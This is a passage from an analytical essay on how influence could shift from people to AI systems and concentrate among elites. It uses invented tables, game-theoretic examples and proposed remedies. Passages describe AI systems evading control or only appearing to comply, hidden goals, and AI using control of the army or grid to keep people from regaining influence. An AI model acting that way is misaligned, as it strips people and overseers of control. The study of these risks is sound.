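Studying a single domain can avoid some of these problems. Legislation is a good candidate because many parliaments publish bills, amendments and votes, while companies usually keep comparable records private. The proposed metric of legislative complexity would not be enough, because laws can become complicated for many reasons and AI can also help people understand them. Testing whose wishes still change the law would be better.

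Suppose a minister gives instructions, drafters write a bill, and a committee of eleven equally influential members amends and approves it. Researchers could rerun this process for 40 past bills with panels of former legislators. They would change the minister's instructions, the committee's preferences or the drafters, one at a time, and record how often the final text changed in an important way. The table shows invented results from before and after an AI system replaced the human drafters.

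| Bills whose result changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Different instructions from the minister** | 16 | 24 |
| **Different preferences on the committee** | 22 | 10 |
| **Different drafters** | 2 | 6 |

Each column happens to add up to 40. Dividing by that total shows that the minister's share of influence rises from 40% to 60%, while the committee's falls from 55% to 25%. Human drafters had 5% before, and the AI drafting system has 15% after. If the system's influence belongs to nobody else, H has fallen from 1 to 0.85. Power has also become more concentrated among humans, because the minister has gained at the committee's expense.

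A typical committee member's share has fallen from 5% to about 2.3%. Measured in logarithms, as for the median earlier, about 21% of this fall comes from the lower H and 79% from the member's smaller share of human influence. An official who saw only that AI drafted every bill might have blamed it for the whole loss.

The test also makes attribution less arbitrary. Researchers can change the minister's instructions and keep the same AI system to measure what she can achieve through it, then change the system and keep the same instructions to measure what she does not determine. But if the company that built the system trained it to prefer certain policies, the 15% could belong to the company. Researchers would need to examine how the company trained the system, or publish H with and without crediting the 15% to the company.

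In practice, the counts would rarely add up so neatly. Two changes might affect the same bill, and dividing each count by the total would then be a convention, as it is in the normalised Banzhaf index. Former legislators in an experiment also have less at stake than serving ones. Researchers could check the results against real events, such as the appointment of a new minister or a change of drafting system.

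The indicator would also need to define where in the decision process measurement starts. If an AI system decides which problems reach the minister, the experiment should include the proposals it discarded, as with the committee's shortlist. Lobbyists, courts and the agencies that apply the law would need separate tests.

Finally, the researchers would have to choose the bills and decide how to weight them. A tax reform should count for more than a law renaming an airport, but any weights would be a judgement about what matters. The researchers could fix the weights before the first test and also publish the results under several alternatives. If they used a similar mix of bills each year, the results would show whether influence over legislation was moving to the minister, the drafting system or both. They would not have to judge how much legislation matters compared with news or business.

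## What if one process leads to the other?

In the legislation example, the minister and the AI drafting system both gained influence that the committee lost. The results measure how much each gained but not why. The counts would be the same whether the minister brought in the system to get around the committee or an agency bought it to save money and strengthened the minister by accident.

Every way of splitting a total has this limit, because it measures the parts without showing what caused them. Kanbur (2003), in *The Policy Significance of Inequality Decompositions*, accepts that dividing inequality into parts can be a first step towards finding its causes, but warns against basing policy on the parts alone.

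### Three dates

Suppose 100 people each start with 1% of all influence. Ten of them gain power until together they hold 55%, as in Case A. Later, AI systems come to hold 60%, and people divide the remaining 40% in the same proportions as before.

| | First date | Second date | Third date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI systems together** | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| **Each of the ten strongest people** | 1% | 5.5% | 2.2% |
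| **Each of the other ninety people** | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| **Median influence** | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| **H** | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **Top tenth's share of all influence** | 10% | 55% | 22% |

The logarithm of the median falls by 0.69 in the first stage, when only inequality among people changes, and by 0.92 in the second, when only H changes. Concentration therefore accounts for 43% of the total fall of 1.61, and transfer for 57%.

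Comparing only the first and last dates gives the same split but is misleading about the elite. It shows a moderate rise in the top tenth's share, from 10% to 22%, but leaves out that the ten strongest people gained far more than that and then lost three fifths of what they had.

The stages could also have come in the opposite order. If AI systems had first taken 60% of everyone's share and ten people had then gained at the expense of the other ninety, the last column would be the same, but the top tenth's share would have gone from 10% to 4% and then to 22%. An indicator has to be measured often enough to capture the middle date, and yearly measurements might miss it if AI progress is fast.

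### Three explanations for the same figures

Even if concentration came first, it may not have caused the transfer. Whether it did depends on what would have happened if the ten people had never gained their extra influence. The table gives three invented possibilities, all consistent with the figures above.

| Without the concentration of power | Median at the third date | Fall in the median caused by concentration, in logarithms |
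|---|---|---|
| **AI systems would have gained nothing** | 1% | 1.61 |
| **AI systems would still have gained 60%** | 0.4% | 0.69 |
| **AI systems would have gained 80%** | 0.2% | 0 |

In the first row, the ten handed over decisions that a more equal society would have kept, so preventing the concentration would have prevented the whole loss. In the second, the two stages were unrelated, and the accounting happens to match the causes. In the third, the ten held back a larger transfer, and the median person would have been no better off without the ten.

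Choosing between these explanations requires comparisons. For example, researchers could look for ministries where one official took over a colleague's duties for an unrelated reason, such as illness, and see whether those ministries later delegated more to AI than similar ones did. Nobody seems to have published such a study. Showing that concentration and transfer tend to occur together would not be enough, because automation could cause both.

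### How automation could do both

Earlier machines also changed who held power. Hadshar notes that the printing press helped shift it from the church to city merchants, and factory machines from landowners to capitalists. Each automated a particular kind of work, whereas AI could automate many kinds at once. Owners of capital would then receive more of what the economy produces and workers would have less to bargain with, which could concentrate power among the owners. It also becomes easier for influence to pass to AI systems when a company no longer needs workers, because fewer people are there who might notice or object to what its AI systems decide.

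*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes a similar argument about governments. It compares a state funded by taxes from AI with oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which depend little on their citizens' labour and so have little reason to look after them. The paper adds that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments have often spent oil money on citizens without giving them much political say. The comparison also supports only the first half of the worry, that the revenue strengthens rulers. Oil cannot do the work of government, so oil states offer no evidence about whether rulers would then lose power to AI.

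### Why a small group might hand over more

A small group could remove the checks that would have limited delegation to AI systems. Hadshar warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove safeguards against concentration of power once these became inconvenient. They could also remove a rule that officials must sign off on AI decisions, and the courts, unions and legislators who might have defended the rule would already have lost influence. Rulers who distrust their officials would have a motive to do this. The result would be more concentration if the AI systems stayed loyal, but if they did not, the ruler would already have dismissed the people best placed to notice.

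Rivalry is another reason to delegate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between states would speed up the automation of warfare and encourage states to automate nuclear decisions, and that it could end with humanity losing control of AI altogether. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), military leaders will inevitably conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI systems should replace human operators. Operations would then become so complex that people could no longer meaningfully oversee them.

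Davidson's *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* constructs several scenarios against its own position. In the first, people who hand more over to AI increase their own share of control but reduce humanity's total. A simple game shows how this could happen. Suppose that at the second date the ten strongest people form two rival blocs, each with 27.5% of all influence. A bloc that delegates its decisions to AI takes 10 percentage points from its rival but loses 5 to the AI systems. The table shows a bloc's final influence.

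| | Rival holds back | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc holds back** | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| **Bloc delegates** | 32.5% | 22.5% |

A bloc gets 5 points more by delegating, whatever its rival does. But if both delegate, each ends up 5 points below where it began, and AI systems hold 10%.

### Why a small group might hold on

Davidson expects a few leaders who deal with each other repeatedly to avoid this trap, and in the game they can under certain conditions. Suppose the blocs agree to hold back, one breaks the agreement, and the other delegates a year later. The bloc that broke it is 5 points better off for one year and 5 points worse off in every later year. Each bloc therefore does at least as well by keeping the agreement if it values influence next year at least half as much as influence this year.

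However, each bloc must be able to see what the other is doing, and a year's lead must not become permanent. People who fear an AI race especially doubt the second condition, because a lead in AI might let one side build better AI and pull further ahead.

Davidson's scenario does not start with a small elite because he thinks it is very hard to argue that such a group would lose its power. If he is right, concentration of power could limit the transfer of influence to AI systems, as in the last row of the table of explanations.

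A commenter asks why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers if good advice is all they need. Davidson replies that AI advisers would be more likely to give too little warning about a relative loss of power than about everyone's death. This is a significant concession because an influence share measures that kind of loss.

David Duvenaud, who helped develop the gradual disempowerment thesis, points out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that even absolute monarchs ended up as figureheads. This is some warning to elites, although the monarchs' power went to other people rather than to AI systems.

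*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when competition between AI systems would favour those that benefit people. Helping people uses up resources that a system could have used to copy itself. Helpful systems can still do better in the long run, because systems that share the same technology may all fail together, and people may restore the helpful ones first. This works only if people can tell accurately enough which systems were helpful and the systems still depend enough on people to restore them.

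The weak point is that checking takes effort, while everybody shares the benefit. People who leave it to others do better, so checking can die out. Concentration might help for a reason suggested by Lo and Zhao's argument, though they do not draw this conclusion. Suppose that checking takes effort equal to 1 unit of benefit and produces 20 units, which people receive in proportion to their influence. Someone with 1% of the influence would gain only 0.2 and would not check. Each of the ten most influential people at the second date has 5.5%, so they would each gain 1.1 and would check. But they would be checking whether AI systems served them, which may not help the other ninety.

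### From AI systems to a few people

Delegating to AI can also concentrate power. Davidson finds gradual disempowerment much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose influence while the owners of capital and the people who control AI keep theirs. Elites could let markets, competition and cultural change take their course, and everyone else would lose power as a result, without anyone having to seize it.

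The supply of AI is already concentrated. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. If thousands of firms let these models make decisions, each firm would see a transfer of influence to AI, but a few executives would gain power if the three companies could steer the models. If the companies could not steer them, a single fault could disrupt many firms at once without anyone gaining from it.

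All these routes are plausible, and more than one could operate at once. The evidence for them is mostly historical analogies and models, which can show that a route is possible but not how often societies would follow it.

### A small part can still matter

Governments might be tempted to deal with whichever process accounts for more of the loss. Economists have faced the same temptation with ethnic inequality. Elbers and colleagues describe a classic study of Malaysia that found differences between ethnic groups made up only 15% of income inequality in the 1970s, and recommended that the government focus on inequality within the groups.

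Kanbur rejects this reasoning. Differences between races or between men and women usually make up less than 15% of inequality, but people may find any income gap due only to race or sex abominable, however little it adds to the total. People also draw part of their identity from their group, so the ratio between two groups' average incomes may matter more to them than the gap's share of total inequality. According to Elbers and colleagues, Kanbur also argues that social stability can break down once the gap between group averages passes some threshold.

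A small transfer of influence to AI systems could also matter if it lets them stop people from taking influence back. Suppose that people are very unequal, with an L_hum of 2, and that AI systems hold a fifth of all influence. In the index that gives AI systems no population weight, the transfer term is then 0.22, only a tenth of the total. But that fifth might include control of the army or the electricity grid, which AI systems could use to keep people from regaining influence.

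The larger part of the fall may also be harder to reduce. Kanbur's test is how much each policy would achieve per dollar. At the third date, transfer accounts for more of the median's fall than concentration does. Suppose that one programme would raise H from 0.4 to 0.44, and that another, at the same cost, would cut the top tenth's share of human influence from 55% to 45%. The first would raise the median from 0.2% to 0.22%, and the second would raise it to 0.24%. The government would therefore help the typical person more by spending the money on concentration, even though concentration accounts for less of the fall.

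### Remedies for each kind of loss

The table shows the most likely direct effects of several remedies. Their indirect effects depend on which of the causal routes is real.

| Remedy | Concentration among humans | Transfer to AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Wider ownership of AI companies** | Reduces it if shares carry a real say | Little effect |
| **The best AI for several branches of government** | Reduces it | Could increase it |
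| **Inspections for secret loyalties** | Reduces it | Reduces it if they also reveal goals that nobody chose |
| **Minimum levels of human participation** | Little effect if one person is enough | Reduces it |
| **Liability for harm that AI systems cause** | Little effect | Reduces it |
| **A tax on AI use** | Reduces it if everyone shares the revenue | Slows it |
| **Companies that people own and AI systems run** | Could reduce it | Could increase it |

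In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar favoured giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that none could overpower the rest. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends inspecting AI systems for hidden agendas and requiring several independent authorisations before military AI takes extreme action. It also warns that spreading powerful AI widely has risks. One is that agreements to limit delegation become harder to reach, because twenty blocs would find it much more difficult to monitor each other than two would.

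Requirements for human participation, such as the minimum levels that RAND suggests, limit transfer more directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* proposes that each country insist on its adversaries keeping human control of their weapons. Sufficient human control helped the world avoid nuclear war, and people can disobey an order that would start one. A country can therefore benefit from human control of its adversaries' weapons, even though it usually wants their forces to be less effective. In the game above, such an agreement would keep both blocs at 27.5%. It would not limit concentration of power, since a dictator could comply too.

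Liability could change the incentive to delegate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms keep the profits from automation while others bear the losses from rare disasters. Without shared ways to verify what AI does, and liability that reflects the risk, it predicts that markets will drift towards a "Hollow Economy", with much activity and little human control. In the game, any penalty worth more than 5 points of influence would make delegation unprofitable. But Lo and Zhao find that when inspectors make mistakes, strong penalties can favour AI systems that evade control or only appear to comply, and good behaviour may fade after the restrictions end.

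The proposed tax on AI use might affect both processes, since it would make replacing people more expensive and raise money to support them. It would also make the government depend on AI for revenue, as oil states depend on oil, which could weaken its reasons to serve citizens. The paper therefore recommends that governments introduce the tax before they lose those reasons.

Other measures reduce one risk but increase the other. Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that the companies they propose, which people would own and AI systems would run, could hasten gradual disempowerment. They reply that without such companies, the returns from automation might well go to the few firms that develop the technology. Accepting that risk could be worthwhile if the human owners could still redirect the companies. If they couldn't, the policy would keep power from concentrating among a few people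 by giving it to AI systems.

How people regain influence also affects how concentrated it is among them. If the 60% held by the AI systems at the third date went back to people in proportion to what they already had, the society would return to its distribution at the second date, with 55% for the top tenth and a median of 0.5%. If it were divided equally among everyone, the top tenth would have 28% and the median would be 0.8%. Kanbur similarly argues that where local elites might capture aid to poor regions, it may be better to send the money to communities that are already fairly equal.

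People also disagree about when to act. Davidson thinks a gradual transfer would give people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI, and that if everyone were losing power, everyone would want to stop it. But at the second date, the ten strongest people have just gained from the trend and may see no reason to limit delegation. By the third date they do have a reason, but they hold only 22% of all influence, and all humans together hold 40%.
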